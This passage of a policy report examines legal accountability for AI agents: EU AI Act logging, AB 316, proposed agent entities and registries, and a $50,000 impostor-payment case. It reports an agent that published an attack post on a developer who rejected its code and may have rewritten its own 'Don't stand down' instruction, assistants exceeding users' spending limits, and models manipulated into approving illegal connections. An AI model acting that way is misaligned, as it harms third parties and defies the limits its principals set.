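These duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment agreed in 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

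Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor how it works. It doesn't require tamper-evident or immutable logs, though vendors of logging software often say it does. Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 mentions hashes, signatures, outside witnesses or any other protection against later changes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter how they work. That may give a provider reason to protect its logs from hackers, but it doesn't stop the provider from rewriting them itself. A company could therefore keep its logs in an ordinary database and comply with Article 12. Tamper evidence may still be worth having, because it gives a court or an insurer more reason to believe the logs.

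Article 12 also leaves open how much detail to record. It sets a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. No such minimum applies to a recruitment agent, so its provider might record every message and tool request, or only errors and version changes. An applicant who suspects that the agent misread her CV would need the fuller record.

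The applicant would also have to act quickly, because a provider may be free to delete its logs after six months, while many legal claims can begin years after the event. Regulators can demand the logs from the provider, but Articles 12 and 19 give the applicant no right to see them. Each company has to keep only the logs under its own control, so the record of one agent may be divided among several companies. China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but those logs may show that a program connected to a site without showing what its user had asked for.

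Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, notice when they are trusting it too readily, override its output, and stop it safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk and degree of autonomy. The article doesn't require a person to approve each action, but for remote biometric identification, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If an employer's agent rejects 3,000 applicants overnight, a stop button might formally satisfy the rule, but it is hard to call the oversight effective if nobody checks before morning.

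Hadfield and colleagues propose another kind of record, a "model deployment card" with information on how agents behave after release. Ana's repairs company could learn from such a card that a model tends to stop following spending limits, but the card wouldn't show what happened in her booking.

### Responsibility under California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Ana lived in California, the repairs company couldn't defend itself against her claim by saying that the assistant had picked the £400 plumber on its own. The law doesn't require anyone to register agents or keep logs.

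Ana would still have to prove whatever her type of claim requires. For breach of contract, she would need to show that the company had agreed to her £150 limit and exceeded it. For negligence, she would need to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused her loss. AB 316 expressly lets defendants keep their other defences, so they can dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. The company could argue that the AI laboratory's model was at fault for losing track of instructions, and both could argue that Ana was at fault because she typed an extra zero.

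A company cannot defend itself by saying that the assistant acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the assistant did. The second argument may let companies partly revive the first, depending on how strictly judges separate the two. Logs could settle whether an action was foreseeable, since a company whose logs show forty earlier overcharges would struggle to argue that it could not have expected the next one.

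MJ Rathbun's operator denied having ordered the post about Shambaugh. In a case like this, AB 316 would prevent the operator from using the agent's independence as a defence. Shambaugh would still have to prove the elements of libel, including that the post made false statements of fact and that the operator was at fault. He would also have to find the operator first, which AB 316 does not help him do.

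### Two proposals for a new legal entity

Estonia's code would attach an agent to an existing person. Some legal scholars want registration to create something new that Ana could sue directly.

Arbel and colleagues call their version the algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*. It is a company that people own and AI systems run, and like an ordinary company, it can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that founders would have to disclose the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own the company), and that a public record would show changes of ownership.

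Suppose Carla, who owns the repairs business, sets up an A-corp to handle bookings.

1. Carla registers herself as the owner and gives the A-corp £20,000 and an account for buying computing power.
2. The A-corp gets a digital certificate that identifies it. Carla hands the certificate to an AI manager.
3. The manager gives Ana's assistant a limited permission under the certificate, to book plumbers for up to £150.
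4. A plumber checks the permission before accepting a job. He should refuse a £400 booking, because it doesn't bind the A-corp.
5. If the manager had carelessly set the limit at £1,000, the £400 booking would bind the A-corp. Ana could sue the A-corp over the overcharge, and the public record would lead her to Carla.

Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp's property to make its managers careful. Whatever an AI system is trying to achieve, it needs money and computing power, and damages would reduce both. The managers should therefore give wide permissions only to systems that share their goals, and should audit the others. A-corps that choose badly would lose their resources and eventually fail. The survivors should behave like single agents with coherent goals, which is how Arbel and colleagues hope to obtain thick identity. Even if this works, it does little to protect anyone who deals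 with an A-corp before it fails. Competition may also favour A-corps that cheat customers and rarely get caught.

The certificate is good protection in contracts, where the other side can refuse to deal without it. But Arbel and colleagues hold that an act without the certificate is not legally the A-corp's act, and an agent can publish a libel or break into a computer without one. If this rule covered such harms as well as contracts, the A-corp could disown the worst things its agents did whenever they left the certificate out.

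Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, may test a related idea, a new legal entity for agents called the AIC. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced a plan to test it in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try new products under supervision and with some rules relaxed.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a registry with three tiers, which would run on a blockchain.

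| Tier | What the operator does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Registers the agent | The agent gets a unique identifier and becomes visible to the legal system |
| Standard | Registers it with a defined set of attributes | The agent becomes a "legal-governance object", and registration brings legal protections |
| Full | Also posts a surety bond and adopts a contract for settling disputes | Money is available for claims, and there is an agreed way to decide them |

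A surety bond is a third party's promise to pay claims up to a fixed sum if the bonded party doesn't. Here, a program on the blockchain would administer the bond, and both people and software could read the contract. Werbach's new category is less clearly a company than the A-corp is. In his summary of the proposal, he doesn't name an owner for the "object" or require one below the top tier to hold assets.

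Operators would join mainly for limited liability, so they could lose what they had put into the venture but not their other property. Registration would also make agents easier to insure, because insurers could see which kinds of agent lead to claims. An A-corp lets operators' agents sign contracts that courts will recognise, without a person signing each one.

### Whether owners could hide behind the entity

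Limited liability encourages useful risks, but it also lets owners leave some of their losses to other people. Suppose an agent earns its owner £50,000 a year and has a 10% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm. The average harm is £100,000 a year, twice what the agent earns, so nobody should run it. The next table shows the owner's average gain or loss, assuming the owner withdraws the earnings each year and a bond costs exactly what its issuer expects to pay out.

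| Arrangement | Owner's average result per year | What victims can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Owner fully liable | Loses £50,000 | £1 million, if the owner has it |
| Entity with £20,000 and no bond | Gains £48,000 | £20,000 |
| Entity with a £500,000 bond and no other assets | Breaks even | £500,000 |

Running a harmful business through an entity with little money can make it profitable for the owner. A large enough bond removes the profit, although half of the harm in this example would still go uncompensated. Real bonds cost more than the expected payout, and their issuers often require the owner to repay them after a claim. That requirement would put the owner's money at risk again and make limited liability less attractive.

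Arbel and colleagues answer the worry about hiding by saying that the owners' names are known, that the law can confiscate the A-corp's assets, and that owners could themselves be held responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. This last rule would help a great deal if courts applied it firmly. Carla could reasonably have checked the £1,000 limit, so she might have to pay. If nobody could have predicted what the agent did, the victim would have to rely on whatever the A-corp still owned.

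Disclosure of owners is also less secure than it sounds. Carla could use a straw principal, such as a cousin with no money. Governments and courts sometimes cut back disclosure too. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a federal duty to report their beneficial owners. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down a rule that had opened similar registers to the general public.

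Werbach relies on *veil-piercing*, in which a court ignores the separate entity and makes its owners pay. Courts usually do this only when owners have abused the entity, for example by mixing its money with their own or using it for fraud. Veil-piercing is a sensible backstop for large losses, but it would cost far more than a £250 overcharge, so the bond protects someone like Ana better. Only the top tier requires a bond, so an operator could stop at the standard tier and get the legal protections without setting any money aside for victims. Werbach does intend the structures to vary with risk, and a reasonable way to do this would be to deny limited liability to any agent that can cause serious harm until its operator has posted a bond.

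A new entity could also weaken AB 316. The law would bar Carla from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but it allows evidence that another person or entity was at fault. She could argue that the A-corp, a separate legal person, had used the AI and that she had not. A legislature that adopted A-corps would need to specify when an owner counts as a user of the AI.

### Voluntary and compulsory registration

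Werbach thinks registration can spread without a government mandate. Legal protections such as limited liability would attract operators, their registrations would give insurers data, and cheaper insurance would attract more operators. Hadfield and colleagues would also start with voluntary registration. The argument is plausible for companies that want customers to trust their agents. But limited liability is worth most to operators whose agents are likely to cause large losses, so a voluntary scheme could attract some of the riskiest businesses along with the most careful. Someone who plans to use an agent for fraud or harassment would not register.

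Arbel and colleagues conclude that voluntary adoption won't be enough and consider legal mandates. A mandate allows penalties for refusing to comply, even before an agent harms anyone, but it works only if the authorities can find unregistered agents. If registration costs £20 and the fine for avoiding it is £500, an operator with a 1% chance of being caught expects to lose £5 by not registering. For registration to be cheaper, the fine would have to exceed £2,000 or detection would have to improve.

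Detection is hardest with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet can require customers to register and cut off those who don't. Once someone downloads a model and runs it on a computer at home, the developer can't see the agent or switch it off. A duty on cloud companies wouldn't cover that computer either. The operator could also remove any identifier the developer built into the software.

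The agent still needs other people's services to do most things, such as a bank to make payments, a telephone company to make calls and a website to publish. A law could require those services to refuse unregistered agents, or it could make those agents' contracts unenforceable. Banks already have to identify their customers, so payments are a promising place to start. But an agent using its owner's login looks like its owner. To exclude unregistered agents reliably, a website would have to check that its other visitors are people. Many people who have never used an agent would then need a personhood credential or an identity check to post a comment.

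That seems excessive for catching agents that mostly do nothing wrong. Requiring Ana to register a program that sorts her holiday photos on her own laptop would make little sense. A duty limited to agents that spend other people's money or sign contracts for them would cover the repairs company's assistant, and banks and booking sites could help enforce it. This narrower duty would not cover MJ Rathbun, which needed only a GitHub account and a blog.

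## Whether these records make anyone accountable

A law can require Ana's repairs company to register its assistant and keep logs, but someone still has to use those records to hold the company accountable for the £400 booking. The argument for building this infrastructure has six premises.

1. The agent that causes the harm is enrolled.
2. The record picks out the agent that acted.
3. The record leads to the person or company behind that agent.
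4. The record is true and complete enough to judge what the agent did.
5. Someone with the power to demand answers examines it.
6. The person or company found can bear the consequence.

If all six premises are true, someone is accountable, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. If each held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only 53%. A perfect log that made the fourth premise certain would raise that share to 59%. The premises are not independent, though, because someone who avoids enrolling an agent will probably hide their money too. Accidents at ordinary companies are therefore much more likely to satisfy all six premises than deliberate attacks.

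### Getting harmful agents to enrol

People who plan to use an agent for fraud or harassment have good reason not to register it. A reader commenting on the article by Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu objected that registries depend on agents to present their credentials voluntarily. The usual reply is that services can refuse agents that don't.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough services would check agents' credentials by choice. Checking costs money and may drive away business, some customers want secrecy, and a company that never asks can say it didn't know. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require businesses to check, and suggest making businesses that don't jointly liable. Unregistered agents could also lose access to the ordinary financial system.

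Refusing to deal with an agent protects only people who have that choice. A pedestrian doesn't choose which AI-driven vehicle to meet, and the victim of a deepfake never deals with the agent that made it. In such cases the check has to come earlier, for instance when the operator rents computing power or opens an account with the site that will publish the deepfake.

Agents that banks turn away may also switch to cryptocurrencies, where nobody has to identify themselves and payments are hard to reverse. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency transactions unless a person explicitly authorises them. That would help with models that stay under the companies' control, but Arbel and colleagues point to a version of one of OpenAI's downloadable models from which users have removed most of the safeguards. Training agents to refuse would probably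 stop a lot of casual misuse and make serious crime less convenient, but it wouldn't end it.

Refusing unregistered agents would burden some honest people. A site must first decide which visitors are agents, although Arbel and colleagues say that people acting for themselves would face no new checks. If the site misclassified 1% of a million human visitors, it would turn away 10,000 people. Such mistakes can do serious harm when the service is essential. DiResta notes that failures in Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, have reportedly kept eligible people from getting food rations.

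The more reliably these records identify people, the greater the risk to users who need anonymity. An activist in an authoritarian country might use a registered agent to publish her articles. Her readers don't see her name, but the registry or an escrow service has it, and the courts that can order its release may answer to the government she criticises. A personhood credential would be safer for her because it contains no name to release, but that would also make it little use to someone her agent had libelled. Services could reasonably accept such credentials for publishing and require a traceable principal for large payments, but some victims of libel would then have nobody to sue.

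The Agent Name Service requires little work from small developers at first. But Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who fixes a single line of code must create a new key, prove control of the domain again, install a new certificate and update the domain's records. They propose a software kit that does all this with one command.

The kit doesn't cover the cost of the optional evidence that would raise an agent's trust score, such as an outside security audit. A $20,000 audit would cost $200 per customer for a developer with 100 customers, but 20 cents per customer for one with 100,000. Services that refuse agents with low scores could therefore shut out small developers who have done nothing wrong.

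### From the agent to someone who can answer

Even if every agent is enrolled, the record may point to the wrong one. In one version of Arbel and colleagues' story about the home network, a user tricks a GPT model into building a network of hijacked computers. The GPT model starts fifteen copies of a cheaper model, which trap an innocent Claude into approving an illegal connection. A log might correctly show that Claude approved it, but an investigator who stopped there would pursue Claude's user instead of the user who tricked the GPT model.

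Signed records of who asked whom to do what would let the investigator trace the request back from Claude. Every company involved would have to keep them, which is far from current practice. The Institute for Security and Technology's workshop report *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* observes that today's logging assumes an identifiable person behind each action. Otsuka and colleagues found no technical standard that covers delegation from start to finish. Srinivasan (2026) argues that emerging liability rules wrongly assume a single agent, and that lawmakers should require traceability before courts have to improvise.

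Tracing the right agent to a person is hard when that person wants to stay hidden. Arbel and colleagues point out that even careful users prefer to stay hidden, since anyone who runs an agent risks a lawsuit. The name on file may belong to a straw principal or to someone who rented out a credential. But the wrong name can still be a useful lead. Someone who sold a credential for $30 may be able to identify the buyer, and has a strong reason to do so if the law would otherwise treat the seller as the agent's principal.

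The operator may also have left out the most damaging entries, but courts rarely need a complete record. In most civil cases they decide which account is more likely, and they can often hold a missing record against the party that should have kept it. If the law required the repairs company to log its customers' spending limits and it couldn't produce Ana's, a judge could reasonably believe her. A logging requirement can therefore help victims even when a company breaks it.

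Records achieve little unless someone with the power to act reads them. California passed a law in 2018 requiring operators of some bots to disclose them, and DiResta found no reported case of enforcement. Ana is unlikely to hire a lawyer over £250, but a regulator, an insurer or a payment company could check for overcharges automatically, much as browsers check certificates against public logs. If the assistant made a million bookings and one in a thousand exceeded the customer's limit by £250, software could quickly find all 1,000 overcharges, totalling £250,000, which would be enough to justify an investigation.

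Finally, the responsible person may have no money, insurance or bond. They can still lose an account or a licence, which may prevent more harm but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed.

### A $50,000 payment to an impostor

In Courtney and colleagues' example of the false supplier, a company's payment agent is about to send $50,000 to an attacker's agent at a look-alike domain. The example is a good test of the whole argument. Suppose every mechanism is in place, the attacker has registered his agent, and the company's agent makes the payment.

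| Mechanism | What it would record | Where the trail stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | The impostor's domain, version and registration date | At the domain, which the attacker may have bought under a false name |
| Personhood credential, if the registry required one | That a real person enrolled | At an unnamed person, who may have rented out the credential |
| Delegation credential | That the company let its agent pay invoices of this size | At the company, since it doesn't show who received the money |
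| Tamper-evident log | The invoice, the agent's checks, the payment and their times | At the edge of the company's own systems |
| Proof of control | That the gateway applied the company's payment rules | At the rules, which may not have required a check against the supplier's known domain |

Both agents are enrolled, and the signatures show which agents took part. Investigators can trace the company's agent to the company, but they may trace the impostor's only to a false name. The best lead to the thief is probably the bank account that received the money, because banks have to identify their customers. Investigators would have had this lead without any of the new infrastructure, and the account holder may be a money mule, someone who receives stolen money and passes it on for a fee.

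The records are much better for judging the company. They might show that its contract listed the supplier's real domain but that no rule required the agent to check the invoice's domain against it. Or the false invoice might include a real order number, suggesting that someone at the company or the supplier had leaked it.

The police, the bank and the insurer all have reason to examine these records, but perhaps too late to recover the money. A court may be unable to act against a thief abroad, and the mule may have nothing left to seize. The company can bear the loss, and may well have to, because it probably still owes the real supplier $50,000.

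If the company has fraud insurance, whether the insurer pays could depend on the log. For instance, the policy might require someone to phone the supplier before the first payment to a new account, and the log could show whether anyone had recorded such a call. The infrastructure would therefore do more to divide the loss among the honest parties than to hold the thief accountable. A one-day delay on first payments to new accounts might have helped more than any of these records.

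### When the record blames the nearest person

Suppose the company also requires a clerk, Priya, to approve every payment. On the day of the fraud she had 300 to approve in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, and her screen showed that the supplier's agent had passed the registry's strictest check. The log entry "Approved by Priya" is genuine, and her employer could use it to blame her for a fraud she had almost no chance of noticing.

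Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator's tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A complete log of their actions would have made them look at fault unless it also recorded what their instruments showed.

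Proof of control could make this worse. Elish describes a similar effect in her account of the 2009 Air France crash. Under certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then can't handle a sudden emergency, only the pilot has officially failed. In the same way, a valid record that the payment gateway followed its rules would leave Priya as the obvious person to blame.

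Records can also clear people. If the log included Priya's workload, what her screen showed and whether she could have delayed the payment, it would be strong evidence that her approval was a formality. Elish cites the Therac-25 radiation machine as a case in which the operator was not blamed. The machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, while its display indicated that it had not delivered the dose. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced them to the software. Elish thinks people are more likely to blame the operator right after a highly publicised accident.

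Good evidence about a machine doesn't always protect the person operating it, though. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Elish reports that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that self-driving mode disabled the built-in safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. There was also evidence against the safety driver, including Hulu records that suggested she had been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

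Priya's employer designs the log, and it has more reason to record her clicks than her workload. Any rule that requires a person's approval should therefore also require a record of how much time and information that person had.

### What would have helped with MJ Rathbun

Shambaugh had to investigate the agent MJ Rathbun without any of this infrastructure. In a February 2026 post on The Shamblog, he wrote that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible in theory but impossible to find in practice. Anyone could run such an agent at home with OpenClaw, a free program, without identifying themselves.

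GitHub's public records showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours into that period (The Shamblog). This pattern made it likely that software was doing the work, but the records didn't show what instructions the software had received. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to own the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Like a digital signature, this would prove control of the account without revealing the owner's name.

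The operator later came forward in a post on the agent's blog. The post was evidence that they controlled the blog, but not of who they were or what they had done during those 59 hours. They said they had set up the agent as a social experiment, told it to fix scientific software and blog frequently, and mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. When it reported comments from other people, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew criticism, they told it to "act more professional" (The Shamblog).

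The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the instruction "Don't stand down", but the agent could edit the file, and the operator said they didn't know when that line had appeared. Shambaugh's 75% estimate that the agent acted without direction therefore covers two possibilities. The operator may have given the agent a combative personality, or the agent may have developed one by rewriting its own instructions.

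A registry entry naming the operator would probably have helped Shambaugh most. *Agents Need Responsibility* (Kellogg, 2025) praises GitHub's Copilot agent for showing both the agent that did the work and the person it acted for. MJ Rathbun used GitHub with no such link to a person. It also published its blog through GitHub, so one company could have required a registered principal for both the code and the attack. Enforcement would have been fairly easy because the agent openly identified itself as an AI. But an operator who wanted to avoid the rule could have told it to pose as a human programmer.

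A delegation credential might have helped the operator more than Shambaugh. The agent had permission to blog about its work, so a list of permitted actions would probably have allowed the post. A rule that a person must approve any post about a named individual could have stopped it, but only if the operator had thought of the rule and read the post before deciding whether to approve it.

A tamper-evident log could have replaced Shambaugh's estimates with evidence if someone other than the operator had a copy. Old versions of the personality file would have shown when "Don't stand down" appeared and whether the agent had added it. Saved messages would have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. A log kept only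 there would have been lost too, even if a witness had kept its hashes.

Refusing to deal with the agent didn't protect Shambaugh. He had refused its code, and the attack was its response.

A second incident made the lack of accountability more obvious by contrast. The news site Ars Technica covered the story using invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. It then admitted that an AI tool had produced them and withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. In The Shamblog, Shambaugh said this showed the system working, because readers knew whom to hold responsible. This accountability came from the publisher having a name and a reputation to protect, and it didn't require cryptography.

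MJ Rathbun's operator had neither at stake. The agent stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, but as DiResta points out, the operator never had to take responsibility. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but kept them private because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. By then the post had done damage, and about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent (The Shamblog).

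### Evidence from real disputes

The false supplier, the home network and many other examples used to argue for this infrastructure are hypothetical, so they don't show that an agent registry, a delegation receipt or an attestation record has ever determined the outcome of a lawsuit, an insurance claim, a prosecution or an audit.

The closest successful precedent is Certificate Transparency, whose logs helped Google force changes at Symantec. But Google controlled a browser that could reject Symantec's certificates, and few people harmed by AI agents have comparable power. In criminal cases, physical evidence such as the phones that Singapore's police seized may matter more than the new records.

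A customer needed only a screenshot to win a well-known dispute over Air Canada's chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that customers could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Moffatt kept a screenshot, and took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia when it refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

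Air Canada's chatbot was on its own website, so nobody needed a registry to find out who ran it. The tribunal was cheap enough to make a small claim worthwhile, and the airline could easily pay. Ana's dispute with the repairs company is similar, and an affordable tribunal would probably help her more than a witnessed log. But screenshots are easy to fake. If Air Canada had claimed that Moffatt's screenshot was fake, a copy of the conversation signed by the airline's server would have been much harder to dispute.
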